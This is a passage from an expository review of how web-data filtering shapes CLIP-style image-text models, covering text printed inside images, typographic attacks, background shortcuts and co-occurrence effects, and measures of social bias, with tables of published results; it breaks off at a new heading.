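The usual argument for filtering is that it produces more accurate models. DataComp chose its filters by their results on standard tests, and the filters did improve those results. Hong and colleagues object that such tests mostly measure object classification, so "quality" comes to mean whatever improves object classification. Pouget and colleagues want developers to stop pretraining on English-only data, though they accept a short final phase of English-only training.

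A filter can raise a model's average accuracy while making it much less accurate for some groups. If a test has groups $g$ with shares $w_g$ and accuracies $a_g$, the overall accuracy is $\sum_g w_g a_g$. Suppose 95% of the test pictures come from Western countries and 5% from elsewhere. If a filter raises accuracy by 2 points on the Western pictures and lowers it by 6 points on the others, the average rises by $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 6 = 1.6$ points, so a developer who looks only at the average would adopt the filter.

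Many of the results support arguments both for and against these filters. English-only training was better on ImageNet and COCO but worse on landmarks, and the CLIP-score filter improved retrieval on COCO but removed regional detail. A developer could reasonably accept these losses in a product for English-speaking users in Western countries, but could not assume they are harmless in a general-purpose encoder.

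The model that trained on global data and finished with English data lost almost nothing on ImageNet, which suggests that accuracy does not require an English-only rule. But the income gap was about as large in models trained on 100 billion unfiltered pairs, so dropping the filters would not by itself make a model work well in poor households. That would probably require new pictures from those households.

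Hong and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a filter also evaluate it for bias. A developer can check pass rates by language and identity term before training, using only a language detector and a text search. Measuring accuracy by region or income requires a trained model and a test set with those labels, such as Dollar Street or GeoDE.

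## Text inside images as a shortcut

A filter that ranks pairs by CLIP score also favours images that have their own caption printed on them. Any model that can recognise letters can easily match a photograph of a mug that reads "Best Sheep Trainer Alive" with the caption "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". Book covers, posters, slides and advertisements often have captions that repeat the text printed on them. Yiqi Lin and colleagues named these parrot captions in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*.

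### How printed words satisfy the loss

In the earlier batch of three animal photographs, each true pair had a similarity of 0.5 and each mismatch 0.3. Suppose that each photograph now has its caption printed in a corner, and that the encoders learn to match the letters, which raises the true pairs to 0.8. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of the right caption rises from 0.79 to 0.987. The pressure to raise the similarity of a true pair further depends on what is left:

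$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ii}} = -\frac{(1 - p_{ii}) + (1 - q_{ii})}{2N\tau}$$

Here $p_{ii}$ and $q_{ii}$ are the probabilities of the right caption and the right image. The pressure falls to about a sixteenth of its former value. The encoders could still improve by learning what a husky looks like, but doing so would barely lower the loss.

In a real dataset, the model still has to learn what huskies look like from pairs without printed captions. Pairs with the caption printed in the image use up part of the training run and teach the model to match the caption to the printed word, a method that fails when the word and the picture disagree.

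### Repeated captions in LAION-2B

To measure how common these captions are, Lin and colleagues ran DeepSolo, a model that locates text in an image and recognises its characters, on 1.99 billion images from LAION-2B. They then compared the set of words in each caption, $C$, with the set of words printed in the image, $T$:

$$r = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

The mug's caption has seven words, four of which are on the mug, so $r = 0.57$. DeepSolo misspells some words, so the researchers also made a fuzzy count that accepts similar spellings. They repeated the analysis on CC12M, whose makers selected pairs by rules and did not use a CLIP model:

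| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words repeated in the image, exact | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Caption words repeated in the image, fuzzy | 30.5% | 16.8% |

About 664 million LAION-2B images, a third of the total, contain text that shares at least one exact word with their caption. The paper's introduction gives the share of such captions as above 90%, but by the paper's own counts it is only 61% even among images that contain text.

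Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand according to what connected the image to its caption. Text in the image matched the caption in 199 pairs, and in 103 of those it was the only connection.

### Erasing the text

Lin and colleagues tested how much the printed words contribute to the CLIP score by painting over them with the surrounding colours. Painting over anything removes information, so they also erased areas with the shape of text taken from other images. OpenAI's small CLIP model gave these average scores:

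| Images that contain text | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.334 |

Erasing all the text lowered the score by 0.038, while erasing random areas lowered it by 0.010. Images that never had text averaged 0.322. The printed words raised the score considerably, but the average without them is still above LAION's cut-off of 0.28, so many of these pairs would probably have passed anyway. Some images even scored higher once their text was gone, because it was a watermark or an unrelated name.

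### Training on text-heavy and text-free data

The researchers then trained small CLIP models on different sets of 3 million LAION-2B pairs:

| Training images | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| No text | 16.2% | 16.4% | 23.4% |
| All contain text | 5.2% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| All contain text, but no caption word repeats it | 13.2% | 16.4% | 20.6% |
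| At least 30% of caption words repeat it | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.0% |
| Every caption word repeats it | 1.3% | 7.6% | 10.3% |

Text in the images did little harm when the captions did not repeat it, but a model trained on images that repeated their captions in full could hardly classify photographs. With 12 million training pairs, the model trained on images without text still outperformed the one trained on randomly chosen pairs, scoring 37.0% against 31.4% on ImageNet.

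Lin and colleagues tested reading by printing single words on blank backgrounds and measuring how similar each image's embedding was to the embedding of its word. Models trained only on images containing text gave higher similarities than those trained on random or text-free samples, so they had learned to match printed words but little about objects.

The shortcut may not explain all of the loss in accuracy. A set in which every caption repeats text from its image consists largely of covers, posters and slides, so it also has fewer photographs of the animals and objects in ImageNet. The row without repeated words controls for the presence of text but not for this difference in subject matter.

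### How filtering adds more repeated captions

Suppose that in 20% of a pool's image-caption pairs, the caption repeats text shown in the image, and that a filter keeps 30% of these pairs but only 10% of the rest. These pairs then make up $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08) \approx 43\%$ of the selected data. A model trained on that data gets more practice at reading text in images, and if a developer uses the model as the next filter, it may favour such pairs even more.

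Several results support the first half of this loop. LAION-2B and CC12M differ in the expected direction, although their other selection rules also differ. Lin and colleagues also grouped LAION pairs by how much the CLIP score changed when they erased the text in the images. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average score of 0.376, compared with 0.319 for pairs whose score rose, so ranking by CLIP score would have put them first. But a small model trained on them reached only 0.6% on ImageNet, compared with 12.3% when trained on the pairs whose score rose.

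Maini and colleagues tested two ways of filtering 64 million LAION pairs a second time. Keeping the half with the highest CLIP scores left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 20.1% against 20.4% for the whole set. Dropping the 14% of pairs whose images contained text matching the caption raised accuracy to 23.1%.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. In the test with words on blank images, OpenAI's CLIP averaged a similarity of 0.317, and a model trained on LAION-2B, a dataset filtered by OpenAI's CLIP, averaged 0.368. But a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs averaged 0.338, so models learn to read from web data even without a filter. Similarities from different models are also not strictly comparable. Lin and colleagues did not use the LAION-trained model to filter a new dataset, so it is an inference that the share of repeated captions would rise again.

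### Masking text before scoring

T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) changes the filter to score only the parts of the image without text. It detects the areas that contain text and fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. A CLIP model then scores the masked image against the original caption, and the filter drops the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original, unmasked images. The detector only has to find text, not recognise it, so it needs about a tenth of the computation of a filter that compares printed words with the caption.

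Maini and colleagues compared the two filters on their 500 hand-sorted pairs, with T-MARS set to drop half:

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept by word matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, no text present | 234 | 99% | 67% |
| Picture, with unrelated text | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Picture and text | 96 | 22% | 48% |
| Text only | 103 | 8% | 7% |
| Nothing | 18 | 100% | 29% |

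Both filters removed nearly all the pairs in which only the text inside the image matches the caption. T-MARS kept twice as many pairs as the other filter when the picture also matches, such as a wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine". It also dropped a third of the ordinary photographs, because it still filters by CLIP score.

On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, it gave these results:

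| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Word matching | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| T-MARS combined with a second filter | 33.8% | 36.2% |

The T-MARS paper's headline gain of 6.5 points on ImageNet comes from combining text masking with a second filter. Masking alone gained 5.7 points. The second filter drops pairs that get low scores from a CLIP model during further training on CC3M, a cleaner dataset. The gain did not extend to retrieval, where Abbas and colleagues list T-MARS at 22.5%, below the 25.1% for filtering by plain CLIP score. Data filtering networks later did better on ImageNet at this scale without masking any text.

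Maini and colleagues also measured the value of each kind of pair by adding it to a base set of 180,000 photographs. Pairs in which the picture matched the caption helped about equally, with or without text in the image. Pairs in which only the text matched did as much harm as mislabelled pairs, and either kind lowered accuracy more than three times as much as a good pair raised it. But the researchers made these text-only matches by printing captions on unrelated pictures. The pictures were therefore mislabelled too, and a real book cover may do less harm.

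### What a model loses without text

Reading is useful for a model that handles documents, shop signs or packaging. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that current chat models that accept images read printed text almost perfectly. Some concepts, such as brand logos, consist partly of text, so a model cannot learn them from images that contain no text.

Lin and colleagues measured the trade-off with BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about images. They trained it on 3 million pairs of each kind and then fine-tuned it for each task:

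| Training images | Questions about photographs | Questions about printed text | Finding a photograph | Finding an image with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| No text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| All contain text | 68.9% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 70.1% |

Removing every image with text improved results on ordinary photographs by at most about one point over the random sample and lowered results on finding images with text by almost 25 points, a poor trade-off for a general-purpose model. But more repetition did not keep improving reading. When the researchers trained only on pairs whose CLIP scores depended most on text, results for finding images with text fell to 60.1%.

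A CLIP model trained on 107 million LAION-2B pairs without detected text gave a similarity of only 0.163 for words on blank images. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for the model trained on all of LAION-2B. Much of that gap may be due to the smaller dataset, but discarding more than half of the images is itself a drawback of the method.

### Misleading words in trained models

A model that relies on printed words makes mistakes when the words in an image name something other than what it shows. This can happen by accident, but when someone adds the words deliberately, it is called a typographic attack. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked inside CLIP for the causes of such errors. They used a sparse autoencoder to split image embeddings into components. For each ImageNet class, they took images of other things that scored highly for the class name,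 and flagged any component that contributed far more to those scores than to the scores of real members of the class.

A manual check of the results left 232 cases, of which 21 came from printed words. Most of the others came from names with several meanings or compound names such as "Egyptian cat". These are counts of kinds of error, not of how often each occurs. Larger models were better at scoring true members of a class above the misleading pictures, but they still made these errors. Fuller prompts raised the measure of this separation by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained directly on the image embeddings handled printed words better than text prompts did, so the embeddings still contained information about the object.

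The errors are frequent when the words are chosen to mislead. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The first two columns of figures, which follow from the results and gains they report, are for the original models:

| Image encoder, smallest to largest | Clean images | Misleading words | Misleading words, reading suppressed |
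|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

Every model lost at least 23 points. The largest model lost the least, but the second largest lost the most, so size alone does not reliably solve the problem. Photographs of real objects give similar results. *SCAM* (2025) is a test set of photographs, taken by nine people, of objects with handwritten words, along with versions of the same scenes without the words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the words lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 models. Hufe and colleagues found a drop of up to 22% in a skin-cancer classifier built on CLIP.

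The last column of the table shows a repair that needs no retraining. Hufe and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the parts of the encoder that gather information from different areas of the image, carry printed words into the final embedding. Switching off at most about 10% of the heads lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads with hardly any labelled data. For five models trained on LAION-2B, they raised average accuracy on another set of images with misleading words from 57.7% to 76.7%, recovering most of the gap to the models' 81.5% average on clean images.

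Many chat models use the embeddings of separate image patches as well as the final embedding, and Hufe and colleagues warn that text in an image may still influence these models through the patch embeddings. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) nevertheless reports substantial gains in question answering from a similar change to the encoders of several chat models. Disabling the ability to read text suits a skin-cancer classifier better than a model that has to read invoices. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that can read or ignore the text in an image, depending on the instruction it receives.

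## Concepts that appear together: combinations and background shortcuts

Like printed words, backgrounds and nearby objects accompany concepts in web images. Most pictures of polar bears, for example, also show snow. These pairings determine which combinations a contrastive model sees often enough to recognise reliably. They also let the model rely on a background or nearby object instead of the concept itself. A model may miss a polar bear on grass because it has rarely seen one there, or because it has learned to identify polar bears partly by the snow around them.

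### Pointwise mutual information

The number of captions that mention two things together depends heavily on how common each of them is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of captions that contain each word, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often and negative if less. Suppose a dataset has 400 million captions with these counts:

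| Words | Captions with the first | Captions with the second | Together, by chance | Together, in fact | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beagle", "lawn" | 100,000 | 1 million | 250 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| "beagle", "snow" | 100,000 | 4 million | 1,000 | 250 | −1.4 |
| "flange", "gasket" | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 200 | 4.6 |

"Flange" and "gasket" appear together in fewer captions than "beagle" and "snow", but their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is much higher because they would be expected to appear together only twice by chance.

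### Unusual pairs in generated and edited images

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) for the captions of LAION-400M, using the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. They selected 200,000 pairs in which one word names a kind of thing in ImageNet, such as "spaniel", and the other names something else that can appear in a picture. For each pair, the language model Llama 3.1 wrote a caption containing both words, such as one describing a blueberry muffin perched on a rifle, and the image generator Flux produced an image from it.

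A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then predicted the ImageNet class in each image. It was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but as with single-concept frequency, this is a correlation between group averages. Across individual images, a 14-point gap between the extremes implies a correlation of only about 0.1.

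Single-word frequency probably does not explain the trend, because PMI divides by it and the highest PMI values are only possible for rarer words, which models usually recognise less well. A larger concern is that Flux may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test, pasting a generated picture of another object at a random place in real ImageNet photographs, at no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. Accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object was an unlikely companion than when it was a likely one, with a correlation of 0.75.

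A pasted object that often appears with the right class may have added evidence for that class, while one that rarely does may have added evidence for a class it usually accompanies. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from any difficulty the model had with the combination itself.

Using a larger model barely helped. Among four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on other photographs edited in the same way, but barely changed it on the generated images. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual combinations in general.

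A model can recognise two things together even if they never appeared together in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues linked success in retrieval tests to the frequency of single objects, and those tests contained only combinations absent from the training data. More examples of each object therefore help with new combinations, even if familiar combinations remain easier.

### Chat models built on CLIP

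Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open chat model that receives images through a CLIP encoder. They trained a version with an encoder trained on LAION-400M and computed the average PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer. Accuracy was 15 points higher on questions with the highest PMI than on those with the lowest, both for open-ended questions about photographs and for questions about text in images. The gap was 4 points on yes-or-no questions. The public version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's encoder, had gaps of 13 and 10 points on the two open-ended tests, so LAION's captions help predict the errors of OpenAI's encoder, as they do for single concepts.

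This evidence about the image encoder is weaker than the evidence from edited photographs. A language model can often produce the usual answer without using the image, so questions with high PMI may be easier to answer that way. Larger encoders narrowed the gaps by only one or two points, which is consistent with either that explanation or a persistent fault in the encoders.

Qu and Xie also conclude that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the words in a question often appear together, whatever the image shows. But their evidence comes from questions whose correct answer is "yes", where better recognition of common combinations would produce the same pattern. Testing for a bias would require measuring how often LLaVA wrongly answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

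### How a background comes to stand for a name

In the batch of three animals, the encoders could lower the loss by matching the name "husky" to snow. In *SAGE* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in bird photographs. The captions usually leave out the background, so if most landbirds appear on land, a photograph of a waterbird on land may match "landbird" better than "waterbird".

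The Waterbirds test measures this by pasting photographs of birds onto water and land backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these results for an OpenAI CLIP model:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The average over the four groups is 87.0%, which hides the problem with waterbirds on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy:

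$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

Here it is 70.1%. The score depends heavily on how a team runs the test. For the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, Ye and colleagues report 27.6% on Waterbirds, while *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports 83.6%. Different prompts probably explain much of this gap, so readers cannot use figures from separate papers to tell which model relies less on backgrounds.

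### CounterAnimal

Most tests of this kind use artificial images or target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used ordinary photographs to build a test that CLIP itself fails. They took 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the photographs. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals and contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

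The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals it fell by 30.2 points, more than for any of the other 20 CLIP models tested, which is to be expected because the researchers had used its errors to choose the groups. The others dropped by 9.4 to 24.2 points, so the difficulty is not peculiar to one model. These are the results for two encoder sizes:

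| Training data | ViT-B/16, easy | Hard | Drop | ViT-L/14, easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

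Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and cleaner data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone does not. Going from LAION-400M to the much larger LAION-2B made little difference. With LAION-2B, a larger encoder reduced the drop from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model, ViT-bigG/14.

The conclusion about cleaner data depends on how one measures the drop in accuracy. Every model in the table made between 1.6 and 2.1 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, and the highest ratio belongs to the ViT-L/14 model trained on DFN-2B, one of the strictly filtered sets. Better models make fewer errors on both groups, which by itself shrinks the drop in percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they measure effective robustness, which adjusts for overall accuracy, but the ratios are a reason to be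 cautious about how much filtering reduces reliance on backgrounds.

Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than comparable CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 classifier trained on ImageNet matched the CLIP model trained on DFN-2B on the easy photographs, at 85.0%, but its accuracy fell by 10.0 points on the hard ones, compared with 14.4 for the CLIP model. This reverses the usual finding that CLIP is more robust. But a CLIP model's mistakes defined the hard group, just as ImageNet models' mistakes shaped earlier tests, so each type of model may look worse on a test designed to expose its own weaknesses.

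### Why the contrastive loss permits the shortcut

Wang and colleagues also proved that contrastive training can produce this shortcut in a simple model with linear encoders. Each example belongs to one of two classes. The animal contributes a number with mean 1 or −1, depending on the class, and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The background contributes a number with mean $\mu$ or −$\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and it agrees with the class in a share $p$ of the training pairs. If background and class disagree at test time, the error rate is at least about

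$$1 - \Phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)^2\sigma_a^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that $\sigma_a = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ is almost 1. Then $\kappa = -1/2.5 = -0.4$, so the model gets at least 66% of the conflicting examples wrong. When background and class agree, the same theorem gives an accuracy of at least 98%.

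The theorem assumes that the background is a stronger and less noisy signal than the animal, and that the two almost always agree in training. It proves that the loss allows the shortcut under these conditions, but not that web data meets them.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object. Each kind appeared against one particular background colour in 80% of cases, and the researchers then tested the model with the colours reassigned. Training with the contrastive loss was no more robust than training an ordinary classifier on the same image encoder. Captions that also named the background colour gave no real advantage. More complete captions are therefore not necessarily enough to stop a model from associating an object with its background.

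### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

Photographs of an animal in two places can differ in more than the background. A flamingo in flight has a different shape from one standing in water, and a vulture in a tree may be further from the camera. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of the CounterAnimal photographs led CLIP to its wrong answers. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides each group from the encoder and measures how far the similarity between the image and the chosen class name falls. An error counts as driven by the background if the most important patches lie mostly outside the animal.

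CLIP's ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

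This count probably understates the role of backgrounds. If CLIP needs both fur and snow to recognise a polar bear, it may misclassify one on grass, even if it bases the wrong answer entirely on the animal. The method would attribute that error to the animal, although the missing snow caused it.

Removing the background avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* cut out the animals with a segmentation model, placed them on grey and enlarged them. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without any background. The 6.5-point reduction is a reasonable estimate of the background's effect, although enlarging the animals also removed differences in size.

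### COVAR's controlled backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a test called COVAR to vary the background separately from other factors. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the size, viewpoint, orientation or position of the object in each of the 33,000 edited images, which brought the total to 396,000. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 on average for how well they preserved the object.

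CLIP's ViT-B/16 model was 23.8 points less accurate on photographs with edited backgrounds than on the originals. Accuracy barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have caused part of the drop, but an editing problem that affected all classes equally would not explain such large differences between them.

Across 18 models, accuracy on the edited backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. These are the four ViT-L/14 models tested at the same image resolution, with the share of errors that the background drove:

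| Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, size also changed | Background-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 31.1% | 29.6% |

Making the object smaller halved accuracy and roughly doubled the share of errors attributed to the background. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but barely changed that share, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a background shortcut.

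Agarwal and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that models trained on curated data such as DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds. The shares for new backgrounds in the table differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. Among models with the small ViT-B/32 encoder, the background drove 23.6% of errors after training on DataComp-1B and 14.0% after training on OpenAI's data, although the DataComp-1B model also used a higher image resolution. Encoder size made no consistent difference either. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the background drove 16.9% of errors for ViT-L/14 and 17.8% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14.

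### An audit of 194 models

The largest comparison so far is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), in which Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 public models trained on 24 datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy on two tests, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, models classify celebrities as blonde or not blonde, and the four groups combine hair colour with gender. In UrbanCars, models classify cars as city types, such as sedans, or country types, such as pickups. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. To do well in all eight, a model has to recognise, for example, a pickup in a city street beside a traffic light.

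The researchers then computed rank correlations between properties of the models and their results:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In 26 comparisons where only the encoder's size changed, a larger encoder raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 4.2 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the scene and the second object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. This pattern would arise if larger models were also better at using context.

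Individual results are erratic. Four models of increasing size trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars. One reason may be that the test has only two possible answers. If a model mislabels 60% of country cars as city cars on every background, its worst-group accuracy will be at most 40%, even though the background has no influence. Prompts can make a model favor one answer in this way. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of prompts, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

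The correlation with data size is partly due to very weak models. Models trained on 13 million CommonPool pairs reached 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% in the worst UrbanCars group, so they could hardly have recognised the cars against any background. The difference nearly disappears between larger datasets, with averages of 60.3% for LAION-400M and 62.2% for LAION-2B. CounterAnimal had also found that adding LAION data had little effect.

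The evidence on curation is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They report an average of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B and 54.1% for those trained on the "unfiltered" CommonCrawl-2.5B, and attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone". But DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, which also has its own encoders and training method, and these could contribute to the gap. CommonCrawl-2.5B may not be unfiltered, either. Hugging Face's *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b* page describes a MetaCLIP model trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs, and MetaCLIP selects and balances its data. If the audit used these models, it compared two curated datasets.

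The audit can't show whether filtering reduces reliance on shortcuts, even by comparing CommonPool with DataComp-1B, which was selected from it. Their averages on UrbanCars are almost equal, at 60.8% for models trained on the 12.8-billion pool and 62.0% for DataComp-1B, but the CommonPool group probably includes models trained on filtered data too. That group's average ImageNet accuracy is 74.7%, exactly the mean of the DataComp team's results for the whole pool, LAION's filter and the CLIP-score filter. The audit gives stronger evidence that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model. Among models that scored 83% to 85% on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%.

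### Changing the data and nothing else

Comparing finished models can show that a weakness is widespread, and testing with edited images can show that the background causes some of the errors. Neither method can easily show which curation step is responsible, because released models also differ in architecture, training length and image resolution. CounterAnimal does not include a count of how many training pairs show vultures in trees, so even the link between the hard photographs and rare combinations is inferred from the model's errors.

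A shortcut can also enter after the web training. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images, and found that it associated a red tint with harmless spots. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. When they retrained the classifier with random changes to the part of the embedding that represents redness, the drop in accuracy shrank from 20.6 points to 5.1. In their broader tests, classifying images with text prompts was less affected by such spurious correlations than training a classifier on the embeddings.

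A direct test of curation would keep the number of polar bear pairs fixed, change the share that show snow, and retrain the same model from scratch. The experiment with coloured backgrounds comes close, but it only fine-tuned a finished model and kept the share at 80%. Another partial test added more photographs with hands to a bird classifier's training data, which improved the classifier.

Balancing concepts one at a time does not prevent background shortcuts, since a dataset can contain as many images of beagles as of huskies and still show every husky on snow. Balancing all combinations is not feasible. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's study can form about 236 million pairs, more than half the number of captions in LAION-400M. A developer would have to choose the combinations that matter for their use and look for them, as the EntityNet project did with its search queries.

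## Gender, race and other social associations

If most photographs captioned "pilot" show men, a contrastive model can associate pilots with men just as it can associate polar bears with snow. Social associations are harder to study than backgrounds because web datasets do not record who is in a picture. Most of the evidence therefore relies on gender and race labels that people or programs assigned by appearance.

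### Who appears and what they appear with

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, distinguish two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share $\pi$. Association bias is the gap between how often a label, such as an occupation, applies to members of the group and how often it applies to everyone else. For a group $s$ and a label $y$,

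$$\text{representation bias} = \left|P(s) - \pi\right|, \qquad \text{association bias} = \left|P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid \text{not } s)\right|$$

If there are several groups or labels, the largest gap counts. Here are two invented datasets of 1,000 pictures, each showing one person, with a target of half men and half women:

| Dataset | Men | Women | Male pilots | Female pilots | Representation bias | Association bias |
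|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0.08 |

In dataset A, 5% of the men and 5% of the women are pilots, so there is no association bias. But most of the people in A are men, so 80% of the pilots are too, and a model trained on A would still get mostly male examples of pilots.

Each measure has a counterpart for trained models. To test for representation bias, researchers show the model pictures that contain no evidence of gender and compare the probabilities it gives to "man" and "woman". To test for association bias, they compare the model's average score for an occupation on pictures of men with its average score on pictures of women.

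### Measuring an association in embeddings

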